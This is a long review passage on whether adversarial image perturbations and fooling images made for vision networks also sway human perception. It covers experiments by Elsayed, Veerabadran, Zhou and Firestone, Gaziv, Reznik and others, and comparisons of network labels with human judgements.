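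Attacks on a network usually follow its gradients, which nobody can compute for a brain. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) relied on transfer instead. A perturbation that fools several networks at once is more likely to fool another, so they attacked ten convolutional networks together and tested whether the perturbations also worked on people.

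The researchers merged ImageNet's narrow classes into six familiar ones in three groups: pets (dogs and cats), hazard (spiders and snakes) and vegetables (broccoli and cabbages). For each photograph, they used an attack of many small steps, with an epsilon of 32, to raise the ten networks' combined probability for the other class in the group. They kept only the images that fooled all ten networks. They also removed photographs that people could have classified by colour alone. For example, photographs with large green lawns nearly always showed dogs.

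The eye sees fine detail only near the centre of gaze, whereas a network receives the whole image at full resolution. Fine changes near the edge of a picture could therefore affect a network without reaching the brain. To prevent this, the researchers put a simulated retina in front of the networks. It blurred each part of the image according to its distance from the centre, based on measurements of monkey vision, picture size and viewing distance. The attack had to work through this blur, so it favoured changes that a person's eye could detect.

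An epsilon of 32 is an eighth of the full pixel range, which is large for an adversarial attack. People could see that the images had been altered, but with enough time they could generally still tell what the images showed.

### Brief exposures and four conditions

Thirty-eight people each completed between 140 and 950 trials. In each trial, they looked at a cross, saw a photograph for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), and then saw ten high-contrast random patterns for 20 milliseconds each. These patterns, called masks, interrupt the brain's processing of the photograph. The participants then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

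The researchers showed the images briefly for two reasons. People make some mistakes on brief exposures even when the photographs are clean, so a weak effect of the perturbation can show up as a change in accuracy. A short exposure also leaves less time for later stages of the visual system to send signals back to earlier ones. This should make human vision more like the networks in the experiment, which process an image in a single pass from input to output.

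| Condition | What people saw | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | An unperturbed photograph | None |
| Adversarial | A photograph perturbed towards the wrong answer | 32 |
| Flipped | The same photograph, with the perturbation turned upside down before being added | 32 |
| Neither answer right | A photograph of something else, perturbed towards one of the two answers | 40 |

Any added noise might make a briefly shown image harder to recognise, so comparing clean and adversarial images can't show much by itself. The flipped condition controls for this by using the same pixel changes, with the same strength and texture, but no longer lined up with the object. Flipping also nearly eliminated the effect on networks. The upright perturbations fooled two networks left out of the search on 57% to 89% of images, while the flipped ones changed those networks' answers on at most 1.5%.

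However, an upright perturbation might also hide more of the object than a flipped one. If it blurs the outline of a dog's ear, the upside-down version will probably miss the ear. The trials in which neither answer was right address this problem. A participant might see an airplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to answer "dog" or "cat". Hiding part of the airplane gives the person no obvious reason to prefer either answer. The researchers perturbed equal numbers of images towards each answer, so someone who always pressed "dog" would match the perturbation half the time.

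### Results by group

Most participants were less accurate on adversarial images than on either kind of control.

| Group | People tested | Less accurate than on clean images | Less accurate than on flipped images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Hazard | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Vegetables | 32 | 21 | 23 |

The comparison with flipped images is more informative, but the number of people who did worse with the upright version is only suggestive. If the perturbation's orientation made no difference, about half the people in each group would do worse with the upright version. Counts at least as high as these would arise by chance about 9% of the time for pets, 8% for hazard and 1% for vegetables. The difference in accuracy over all trials is stronger evidence, because a difference that large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand for pets and for vegetables, and one time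 in 20 for hazard.

When neither answer was right, people chose the class favoured by the perturbation more than half the time in all three groups. The bias was strongest for hazard and weakest for vegetables. Oddly, hazard gave the weakest evidence in the comparison with flipped images, although it also had the fewest participants.

Elsayed and colleagues also measured how quickly people answered. When neither answer was right, the bias was statistically significant among fast answers but not slow ones. When the right answer was available, people tended to respond more slowly to adversarial images than to controls, though only two of the comparisons were significant. The researchers suggest that the perturbation makes people more confident when the image contains no real dog or cat to compete with it, and less confident when the image does. This explanation fits the data, but they proposed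 it after seeing the results and did not ask people how confident they were.

### Comparing two versions of one picture

The first experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) is the 2018 experiment reanalysed, though readers could easily mistake it for a replication. It has the same 38 participants, in groups of 35, 24 and 32, and the paper's data statement confirms this. The new analysis makes the size of the effect clearer. People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one (95% confidence interval).

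The researchers named several weaknesses in this experiment. The epsilon of 32 was larger than in most attacks on networks. Participants had to answer "dog" or "cat", so they couldn't report that a perturbed dog looked like some third thing. The perturbation might also have partly covered the object. To test this, the researchers gave 50 other people unlimited time to tell perturbed cats from perturbed dogs. These people still made errors on 13.5% of the adversarial images and 8.9% of the controls, so some of the original effect could come from hidden parts of the object.

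Their Experiments 2 to 4 used smaller perturbations, with an epsilon of 2, 4, 8 or 16, and unlimited viewing time. Participants saw two nearly identical versions of one photograph side by side and chose which one looked more like, for example, a cat. The photograph's visible content could not determine the choice, because both versions shared it.

The researchers used six networks to make these perturbations. At each step of the search they randomly rotated, shrank and shifted the image, so that the perturbations would work at different screen sizes and viewing distances. They kept the simulated retina, although they found no reliable sign that it strengthened the effect on people. Between 389 and 396 people took part in each experiment. Each participant made 96 choices and answered eight check questions with obvious answers, such as whether an ordinary dog or an ordinary cat looked more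 like a cat.

| Experiment | The two versions | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat perturbed to raise the networks' "cat" score, and the same cat perturbed to lower it | One version is simply sharper |
| 3 | A photograph of something else perturbed towards "cat", and the same photograph with that perturbation mirrored left to right | People choose the version that looks more distorted |
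| 4 | A photograph of something else perturbed towards "cat", and the same photograph perturbed towards "truck" | The question makes little sense, so people may interpret it in different ways |

Experiment 4 best addresses the doubts about the other two. In some blocks of trials, participants chose the more catlike version of each pair, and in others they chose the more trucklike one. Someone who always picked the sharper or more distorted image would pick the same image for both questions, agree with the networks once and disagree once, and score 50%. People can score above 50% only if their choices depend on the class in the question.

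The weakness of Experiment 4 is that it is rather strange to ask which of two omelettes looks more like a cat, whereas the question in Experiment 2, which of two cats looks more catlike, is natural. A further test for Experiment 3 found that the adversarial versions looked more distorted than the mirrored ones, but that people did not base their choices on this.

In all three experiments, people chose the version that the networks favoured more than half the time. Averaged over the four perturbation sizes, the bias was 3 to 5 percentage points above chance in Experiment 2 and 5 to 7 points in the other two (95% confidence intervals). The bias grew with perturbation size (epsilon) and was above chance for every class tested. In almost all conditions of Experiment 4, the researchers found no sign that a few unusual images had produced the result.

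### How small the effect is

In Experiment 4, at an epsilon of 2, people followed the perturbation on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network not used to make the perturbations.

Suppose the perturbation determines some answers and the rest are coin tosses. A rate of 52% then means the perturbation determined 4% of people's answers, while 85.3% means it determined about 71% of the network's. Inattention lowers the human figure somewhat, as Veerabadran and colleagues point out, but it cannot explain much of the gap. People as susceptible as the network would have to guess blindly on about 94% of trials to score 52%, and few such people would have passed the checks.

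A bias of two percentage points can't be detected in one person's answers and only becomes clear over hundreds of people, because chance alone often produces larger differences. For example, 100 tosses of a fair coin will often give 45 or 55 heads. In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a co-author of both papers showed an audience one pair with an epsilon of 2 and estimated that about 50% more hands went up for the "cat" version. The average in the experiment was 52 choices to 48, or about 8% more, so the show of hands over a single pair exaggerated the effect.

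Participants mostly didn't feel that the perturbation had influenced them. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that they typically described their choices as arbitrary, and that they still saw the original object clearly. Even with an epsilon of 16, people made few errors when asked what a single perturbed image showed.

The images that influenced a network most were not always the ones that influenced people most. Across images, the correlation between influence on people and influence on a network that had not been used to make the perturbations was 0.13 in Experiment 2, 0.29 in Experiment 3 and 0.18 in Experiment 4. The true relationship may be stronger. If the trials were spread evenly, each image received only about 24 human judgements, so guessing alone would move its score by around 10 percentage points and hide much of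 any real agreement.

### Convolutional and self-attention networks

The earlier experiments couldn't show whether the effect depends on the type of network. Convolutional networks first process small patches of an image, as early visual areas of the brain do, while self-attention networks such as vision transformers can compare distant parts of an image directly. Veerabadran and colleagues trained networks of both types on the same data, to almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (86.3% and 86.6%).

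In a repeat of Experiment 4 with perturbations from each type of network, people followed the convolutional perturbations on 51.5% of trials and the self-attention perturbations on 52.5%. Both figures are reliably above chance, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

Experiment 5 compared the two types of network directly. In it, 396 people saw pairs of images perturbed towards the same class with an epsilon of 16, one by each type of network, and chose the version that looked more like that class. They preferred the self-attention version. This preference was 0.91 times the standard deviation between people, compared with 0.13 times for the difference in the previous test.

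This could mean that self-attention networks rely on features closer to those people use. In a separate test with images whose shape and texture suggested different objects, the self-attention network relied on shape more often than the convolutional one did (46.9% against 41.7%). Its perturbations also contained more edges, often along existing outlines in the photograph. People tended to prefer the image whose perturbation had more edges, but the correlation was only 0.16.

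Experiment 5 lacks the control that makes Experiment 4 convincing. Both images in a pair were perturbed toward the same class, so a person who always chose the version with more visible structure would choose the self-attention version whatever the question. The researchers found no difference in brightness or contrast that could explain the preference, but did find a difference in edges. One could test this by also asking which version looked more like an unrelated class. If people still preferred the self-attention version, they would be responding to its structure in general rather than to signs of a particular class.

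### Why people follow the perturbation

Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to the higher-order statistics of natural images. These are regularities that involve many pixels, such as the texture of fur, rather than average brightness or contrast. Experiment 4 supports this view because people's answers depended on the class in the question. The success of both types of network also suggests that the shared sensitivity comes from the images themselves rather than from the resemblance between convolutional networks and the visual cortex. The explanation is still vague because nobody has identified which statistics matter.

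The way the images were made probably favoured cues that many networks share. Each perturbation had to work on several networks at once and, from Experiment 2 onwards, to survive rotation and shrinking. These requirements tend to exclude perturbations like Nakkiran's, which exploit the quirks of one network. The findings therefore apply to patterns that many networks use, and a perturbation computed for a single network may not influence people at all. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found that perturbations made with an ordinary network had no targeted effect on people, but those made with adversarially trained networks had a strong one.

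Disturbed edges are a more specific possible explanation for the errors. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that their perturbations often broke up the outlines of objects, sharpened other edges, changed textures or added detail to dark areas, where small changes are easier to see. They did not test whether any of these changes caused the errors. The only relevant measurement is the correlation with edges in Experiment 5, which is weak. This explanation is also compatible with the one based on image statistics, since the arrangement of edges is one of the regularities that could distinguish a cat from a truck.

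When epsilon is large, the perturbation probably biases people's judgement partly by obscuring the object. The errors that people made with unlimited time are evidence for this. So is a remark from a participant in a separate study, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), who thought that an attack might be "blurring part of the object/class into the background". In that study, images from common attacks fooled people who had enough time to look. But obscuring does not explain Experiment 4 well, because a change of 2 in a pixel value hides practically nothing, and the photographs contained neither of the two things that people were asked about.

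The last explanation is that people are vulnerable when they have too little time for feedback between visual areas. Masking is an established way to study such feedback, and Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025) combined it with brain recordings in *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*. Elsayed and colleagues thought that their perturbations fooled people only under time pressure. They suggested this might be because feedback protects people from adversarial images in general, or only from images designed for networks without feedback.

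Their evidence that extra time removes the effect was thin, consisting mainly of their own inspection of the images and an email survey in which 13 participants looked at one picture of a spider. The later test with cats and dogs weakens the claim further. With unlimited time, the upright perturbation still raised the error rate by 4.6 percentage points over the control, within the range of 4 to 9 points for brief exposures. The people and settings were different, so this comparison doesn't show that time makes no difference. But Gaziv and colleagues also found that the effect of their perturbations hardly changed between 100 and 800 milliseconds. The bias can therefore occur without time pressure, though short exposures may make it easier to measure.

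Recent work has extended these experiments more than it has repeated them. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports informally, without a controlled experiment, that when an attack with an epsilon of 8 defeated an unusually robust group of networks, the change fairly often altered what people saw too. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) used computer-generated digits near the boundaries between a network's classes. People gave nearly unanimous answers for most of them but disagreed about others, so an image that is ambiguous to a network is only sometimes ambiguous to people. Neither study tested people with paired photographs and tiny perturbations, and the evidence for a bias at an epsilon of 2 still comes from Veerabadran's team.

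### Shared cues and functional labels

A perturbation that raises a network's "cat" output also makes people slightly more likely to call an image catlike. At least some of the patterns that drive this output must therefore be related to cats by human standards, even if nobody can identify them. This supports the label "cat detector" when it is read as a statistical claim, because some misfires would then be responses to faint but real signs of a cat in pictures without one.

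The evidence is indirect, since people and networks could respond to different parts of the same perturbation. A network might rely on a texture, for example, while people notice a slightly altered edge. The cues they share are also limited. Reznik and colleagues found that robust networks predicted people's choices at about chance on images designed to make those networks disagree with one another.

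The results do not show that perturbations fool people the way they fool networks. A network classifies the perturbed omelette as a cat, whereas a person still sees an omelette and chooses the more catlike version only because the task requires an answer. Forced choice is useful because it can pick up information that people cannot report. In *Can You Hear Me Now?*, Lepori and Firestone argue that comparisons between people and machines can misjudge how much the two have in common, because people cannot explicitly report much of what they perceive. In an extreme case, some patients with damage to the visual cortex cannot say which way a line is tilted but can still answer correctly when they must choose between horizontal and vertical. Such a choice is evidence that the brain has registered something, but not that the person has seen a line or a cat.

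The experiments provide no direct evidence about face detectors. None of the classes consisted of human faces. The attacks raised class outputs, often summed over many ImageNet classes such as dog breeds, and the researchers didn't examine any hidden units. People's choices don't show which brain cells responded to the perturbation.

A variant of Experiment 4 could test the label of a single unit. One version of a photograph would raise the activation of a unit labelled "face", and the other would raise that of a unit labelled "airplane". Participants would choose the more facelike version in some blocks and the more airplane-like one in others. If their choices followed the perturbations, the pattern that excites the "face" unit would look at least slightly facelike to people. This still wouldn't show that the rest of the network uses the unit to signal faces.

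Two studies come closer to the brain's face detectors. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) applies very small perturbations to network models of the brain's face, body and scene areas. Yuan and colleagues (2020) trained a network to match face cells in monkeys, used it to alter images, and then tested both monkeys and people. Their changes were much easier to see than those in the 2025 study.

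## How far people and networks agree about images made to mislead

People can see fooling images and larger perturbations, unlike the smallest perturbations, so researchers can ask them what these images look like and compare their answers with a network's. Published agreement rates range from about 90% down to chance. Much of this variation comes from differences in how studies count agreement and which images and answer options they use.

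### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine sometimes gives surprising answers about pictures and asked them to guess its answer for each one. Their eight experiments used five sets of images, none of them made with human vision in mind. Two sets, 48 pattern-encoded fooling images and eight images of static, came from Nguyen and colleagues. The others were 100 handwritten digits altered until a network misclassified them, 22 photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and 106 computer-drawn objects whose surface texture misled a network from several angles.

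For each experiment, Zhou and Firestone reported the share of people who matched the machine more often than chance and the share of images on which people did so. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers later used the same data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) to calculate average agreement, the share of a typical participant's answers that matched the machine's.

| Images | Choice | People above chance | Images above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
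|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern-encoded | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 94% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Pattern-encoded | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 71% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Pattern-encoded | Machine's label, from 48 | 88% | 79% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Pattern-encoded | "What is this?", from 48 labels | 90% | 81% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static | One of eight images to fit a label | 81% | 100% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
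| Altered digits | One of the nine other digits | 89% | 73% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 100% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with a misleading texture | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 78% | 59.6% | 50% |

Asking people "What is this?" instead of asking for the machine's answer barely changed how much they agreed with the network, so the agreement doesn't depend on people's theories about machines.

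The share of people who agree with the machine more often than chance can differ from the share of images with above-chance agreement, and neither is a rate of agreement. A person's score adds up 48 answers, so a minority of easy images can lift nearly everyone above chance. Suppose everyone agrees with the machine on 12 images, and people agree with it 45% of the time on the other 36. About 90% of people would match the machine on more than half of the images, although only a quarter of the images would show above-chance agreement. Something similar may explain why 91% of people but only 71% of images were above chance when people chose between the machine's first and second labels. For images of static, the share of images above chance was larger than the share of people. Each participant made only eight choices, so bad luck left some of them below chance, while each image collected answers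 from 167 people, so luck mostly cancelled out.

### Agreement without recognition

With 48 labels to choose from, a person guessing at random will match the machine on an average of one image in 48. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, plus half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that if participants guessed at random, about 26% would get two or more matches and 37% would get exactly one, so 45% would count as agreeing. The real figures of 88% and 90% are well above that, but none of the 335 participants matched the machine on half of the images. Dujmović and colleagues accept the rule as a test of whether people beat chance, but readers may mistake the 88% for the rate of agreement, which was 10%.

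The drop from 74% agreement with two labels to 10% with 48 also suggests that people rarely recognised an object. If someone recognises a share *r* of the images and guesses at random on the rest, the expected agreement with *k* options is *r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*. With two options, 74.2% agreement implies that *r* is about 48%. The same *r* predicts about 50% agreement with 48 options, five times the 10% observed.

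Partial clues explain the numbers better. As an invented example, suppose a person does not recognise the object in a picture and can tell only that it is orange and curved. Six of the 48 labels fit this description, including the machine's. If the person can choose any of the 48, they guess among those six and agree with the machine 17% of the time. If they choose between the machine's label and one other picked at random, they agree about 95% of the time, because only five of the 47 other labels fit. If every label on offer fits, the same clue does not help and agreement falls to chance.

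People's choices among the 48 labels fit this account. On average, the network's label was only the ninth or tenth most popular, and for at least 75% of the images people most often chose a different one. Agreement varied greatly between images. One that the network classified as a chain-link fence looks like a chain-link fence, and another, classified as a computer keyboard, has rows of rectangles. For 21 of the 48 images, however, Dujmović and colleagues found agreement at or below chance. The network's label was still among people's five most popular choices for 63% of the images, against 10.4% by chance.

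Zhou and Firestone thought it unlikely that people had truly recognised most of the images. They distinguish looking *like* something from looking *to be* that thing. A cloud, for example, can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. Neither a classifier with a fixed list of labels nor a participant in a forced-choice task can express this difference. On this view, people and networks were both picking the most suitable label from a limited list. That makes the comparison fairer than it first seems, but it also means that they can agree on a label without agreeing that the object is there.

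### Changing the options and the images

If people choose labels from partial clues, they should agree with the network less often when the wrong labels also fit those clues. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the fooling images and four labels for each. One group saw the network's label with three random ones and chose the network's 49.8% of the time. For another group, the researchers picked three wrong labels for objects that shared a visible feature with the image. For example, an image with a glowing orange curve, which the network classified as a volcano, had "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives. Agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The network also had all these labels available, but it gave the label it chose more than 99% confidence.

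Deliberately choosing difficult alternatives mainly removes the help that people get from ruling labels out. A clear photograph of a volcano would still pass this test easily, since nobody would call it a table lamp. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, cite the study as an example of how the choice of images and labels can strongly affect whether researchers find similarities or differences.

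Agreement between people and networks also depends on which images are tested. Nguyen and colleagues had made five fooling images for each class. For ten classes, Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the named thing, then asked new participants to choose among four labels for each selected image. Agreement was well above chance for the best images and well below it for the worst, although the network was equally confident about both. If the network's "penguin" category had much in common with people's, replacing one penguin image with another should not reverse the result. The limits of human eyesight are a poor explanation for the difference, because the same method made both sets of images and there is no reason to think that only the worst ones depend on detail too fine to see.

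On some kinds of image, people agreed with the network no more often than chance. With ten labels to choose from, they agreed on about 26% of fooling images made for ImageNet classes, but on only slightly more than 10% of pattern-encoded images made for digit classes, and at chance on static images made for digit classes. In another test, people saw five photographs of a class and three images of static made with gradient steps, and had to pick the static image that the network assigned to that class. They did no better than chance, either overall or on any single image. Agreement was higher for the evolved static that Zhou and Firestone used. They noticed that many of those images contain a small object-like patch near the centre, which may explain the difference.

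The last experiment used 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks put in the same class with high confidence. People chose the networks' label more often than chance when the alternatives were random, but less often than chance when the alternatives shared features with the image. The researchers had first removed images that actually depicted the class, which lowers agreement by design. Even so, people evidently don't always use the features that many networks share. Zhou and Firestone had conjectured that visible attacks which transfer between accurate systems would tend to produce images that people judge to resemble the target. The result supports this if resemblance means that people prefer the target label to random labels, but not if they must also prefer it to other labels that share features with the image.

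### Noise that matches a photograph

These experiments start from a class label. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started from photographs and looked for other images that a network processes in the same way. They call these images model metamers, after physically different colours that look identical. The procedure is as follows:

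1. Show the network a photograph and record the activations at one stage.
2. Start from random noise and change its pixels, step by step, to bring the activations at that stage closer to the recorded ones.
3. Keep the image only if its activations match those of the photograph far better than two random photographs match each other, and only if the network gives both the same class.
4. Ask people what the image shows, with 16 categories to choose from.

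Each stage of these networks receives only what earlier stages pass on, so two images that match at one stage also match at all later ones. If people and networks ignored the same differences between images, people should be able to recognise metamers from every stage.

In all ten standard vision networks, people could recognize metamers only from the early stages, which look much like the original photograph. Recognition fell through the later stages and came close to the chance rate of 6.25% at the last one, where many of the images resemble noise. People's answers to these images had no detectable pattern. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, and training networks to rely less on texture did not help.

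A late-stage metamer causes an unusually broad error because it affects a whole stage at once. If a unit labelled "dog" responds strongly to a photograph of a dog, that unit and those around it will usually respond about as strongly to the matching noise as to the photograph. Checking whether several units agree would not reveal the error, since their combined activity is nearly the same for both images.

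Much of the mismatch between people and networks is specific to individual networks. Other networks, like people, usually failed to recognise a network's late-stage metamers, and the ones they did recognise tended to be those that people recognised. Each person may also have their own sets of images that they cannot tell apart, but nobody can compute a person's metamers to check. Feather and colleagues doubt that such quirks are inevitable in recognition systems, because changes to training and architecture substantially reduced them in networks.

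Adversarial training, one of these changes, made late-stage metamers easier to recognise, while training on random perturbations of the same size did not. The metamers were still harder to recognise than photographs. The researchers note that offering only 16 options inflates the scores, since a person can choose correctly even from a badly distorted image.

### Images that divide two networks

Comparing people with one network at a time makes it hard to tell which network is closest to human vision, because accurate networks mostly agree about ordinary images. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, therefore made images that two networks classify differently. If network *A* classifies an image as a 7 and network *B* classifies it as a 3, any human answer is evidence against at least one of them as a model of human vision.

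The search maximises a score for each pair of networks:

min{*p*_A(7), 1 − *p*_A(3), *p*_B(3), 1 − *p*_B(7)}

Here *p*_A(7) is the probability network *A* assigns to the image containing a 7. The score is the smallest of the four terms. If *A* gives 95% to 7 and 2% to 3, while *B* gives 90% to 3 and 15% to 7, the terms are 0.95, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.85, so the score is 0.85. The researchers kept images that scored at least 0.75.

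Golan and colleagues also avoided the forced choice. They showed 30 people 720 of these images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits, and had them rate the probability of each digit separately from 0% to 100%, so people could give every digit zero. The networks could do the same because the researchers replaced softmax with a separate yes-or-no probability for each digit.

When both networks were ordinary classifiers, the images were mostly meaningless to people, which was evidence against both. As with CLIP, the lack of a "none of these" answer cannot explain this. One classifier still detected digits in unrecognisable images even though its training had included diverse images without digits.

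The results were different for generative models, which learn what images of each class look like. When a generative model and an ordinary classifier disagreed about an image, people almost always saw the digit that the generative model had detected. A generative model also predicted people's ratings of digits best, and a hybrid of the two approaches did best on small photographs. At least for small images, this supports the suggestion by Nguyen and colleagues that generative models might be harder to fool. However, no model fully explained the human answers.

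### Perturbations from robust networks

The strongest evidence that adversarial training brings networks closer to people comes from Gaziv and colleagues, who used networks to change what people report seeing. They altered photographs either to stop a network from assigning the correct category or to make it assign a particular wrong one. They then showed 119 people the images for 200 milliseconds each, with no visual mask, and asked them to pick one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

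The researchers limited the total size of each change, not the change to any one pixel value. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the square root of the summed squared changes could be at most 30. Two ordinary ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130 on this measure. A change of 30 spread over 150,528 pixel values has a root mean square of about 20 on the 0 to 255 scale. Random noise of that size hardly affects what people recognise.

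With perturbations from a robust network, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target category within the same limit had as little effect as perturbations from an ordinary network, so the robust network's perturbations were a much more efficient way to change which category people saw. They also worked on images unlike those used in training. People chose the target 55% of the time when the starting images were arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media, and 70% when they were noise.

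People were less sensitive than networks, and needed about twice as much perturbation as a second robust network to show the same disruption. The percentages include a correction for inattentive answers, and some images had only two human judgements. But these details cannot explain the difference between 60% and 11%.

The people in the experiment may not have been making mistakes. Golan and colleagues point out that a large enough perturbation may turn the picture into a valid example of the new category. If so, a person who calls the altered dog a crab is describing the image correctly, and the robust network's "crab" response is also correct. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the network and people rely on many of the same features to identify a crab. It doesn't test whether they draw the boundary of the category in the same place, because the researchers did not search for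 images on which the network and people disagree.

### Robust classifiers on disputed images

Reznik and colleagues carried out that harder test in 2026, with Golan as a co-author. They took their four robust classifiers, from ResNet-101 to Swin-L, and searched for images that made two of them disagree. Searching over raw pixels often produces nonsense, so they used BigGAN, a program that turns a list of numbers into a picture resembling its training photographs. An evolutionary search adjusted 130 numbers to minimise

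−log *p*_A(lion) − log *p*_B(race car),

which is low only if classifier *A* is confident of a lion and classifier *B* of a race car. With six pairs of classifiers, 56 ordered pairs of classes and three images for each combination, this gave 1,008 images.

Sixty people judged 168 images each, with no time limit. They chose between the two classes and stated whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Every image received ten judgements.

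| What predicts one person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A classifier used to make the image | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| One of the four classifiers, on images made with the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| One of 17 other robust classifiers (average) | 67.3% |
| Another person (average) | 81.3% |
| The majority of nine other people | 85.0% to 86.8% |

The agreement of about 50% in the first row is partly arithmetic, so it doesn't by itself show that robust classifiers predict people's choices no better than chance. The two classifiers always give opposite answers, and a person must choose one of them, so each human answer agrees with exactly one classifier. Agreement across the four classifiers therefore has to average 50%, however well they would predict people's choices on images where they don't disagree.

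The arithmetic still allows one classifier to score well above 50%. If one had drawn its boundaries where people do, it could have scored about 86%, and the other three would then have averaged about 38%. Reznik and colleagues checked this with simulated participants whose choices followed one classifier's outputs. That classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9% on the images designed to expose its disagreements. With real participants, none of the four stood out as more human than the others. Ambiguous images do not explain this, since agreement stayed between 45.3% and 54.5% even for images on which all ten people gave the same answer.

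Still, the search looked for each classifier's worst cases, which may be rare. The 17 other classifiers give a fairer comparison for judging robust networks in general. They had no part in making or selecting the images, so the selection didn't force them to disagree with people half the time. The comparison also measures how often one classifier agrees with one person, and how often two people agree with each other, on the same images. A majority vote would be too high a standard, because it averages out individual quirks and predicts people's choices better than any one person does.

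On this comparison, classifiers agreed with people 67.3% of the time and people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%, so the classifiers covered about 35% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement and people covered about 63%. The gap may still be larger than it would be on a random sample of pictures, because the 17 classifiers had similar training to the four used in the search and may share some of the weaknesses that the search exploited. However, the classifiers agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, no more than they agreed with people, which means that many of their errors differ from one classifier to another.

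People and classifiers also disagree on images that nobody selected to make them disagree. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, generated 300 pictures between a duck and a rabbit and compared people with eight ImageNet classifiers. The classifiers switched from "duck" to "rabbit" at a more ducklike point than people did. Most of them also leaned towards "rabbit" in a second series, between an elephant and a rabbit, though less strongly. The midpoint of each series comes from CLIP and is not a correct answer, so the results show only that people and classifiers divide the series in different places.

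The results of Gaziv and colleagues and of Reznik and colleagues are compatible. Gaziv and colleagues used a robust network to turn a real photograph into a nearby image that the network confidently assigned to another class, and people often agreed with the new class. Reznik and colleagues kept only images on which two robust networks disagreed. Their images did not have to stay near any photograph, and adversarial training directly constrains a network's answers only near its training images. The type of training may also matter. Reznik and colleagues' classifiers had learned to resist small changes to every pixel value, whereas Gaziv and colleagues mainly used networks trained to resist changes of limited total size, and found that networks trained the first way had a significantly weaker effect on people.

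Adversarial training narrows the gap between networks and people, but greater robustness to attack doesn't seem to narrow it further. Reznik and colleagues found no significant relationship between the robustness of the 17 classifiers and their agreement with people. Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between the robustness of 25 adversarially trained networks and how recognisable their metamers were.

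### Human words for a network's categories

A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs justifies a class output's label for those photographs, but stranger images show that the label is an incomplete description. The image that the network classified as a volcano contains an orange curve, which people associate about as readily with a table lamp. "Orange curve" therefore better describes what people see in it. But this doesn't fully describe what drives the output, because the network classified the image as a volcano rather than a table lamp with more than 99% confidence, so it must have used something that people did not.

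A label such as "closed-outline detector" can mislead even when nobody is trying to fool the network. Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell closed outlines from open ones, and it reached 99.95% accuracy on new images of the same kind, compared with about 88% for people. Its accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers changed the colour or thickness of the lines. Another network, given only small patches of the image, still reached nearly 90%, mainly by detecting the loose end of a short line. Both networks could therefore classify the original images accurately without detecting closed outlines as such.

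It is reasonable to use a human word for a network's category if the network agrees with a person about as often as another person does. Perfect agreement would be too strict a requirement, since two people agreed on only 81.3% of the disputed images in the 2026 study. The 17 robust classifiers fell short of this human rate, but the images were chosen because similar classifiers disagreed about them. The result therefore casts more doubt on where the classifiers' "lion" category ends than on whether it includes ordinary photographs of lions.

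The choice of alternatives also matters when people name hidden units. Volunteers shown the images that most activate a unit may accept "dog" if the only other option is "airplane". Also offering "fur" and "snout" would test whether they see a dog or only a feature that dogs share with other animals.

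## Face cells and face areas in the brain when no face is present

Physiologists named face cells much as researchers later labelled network units, by showing a limited set of pictures and noting which drew the strongest responses. In the early 1980s, Charles Gross and colleagues found neurons in monkeys' temporal lobes that fired more to faces than to other things, such as hands or faces without eyes. *Learning Invariant Object and Spatial View Representations in the Brain* describes similar discoveries by another group. Most later work concerns the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects. Many face cells there cluster in small patches, which lie in similar places in different monkeys.

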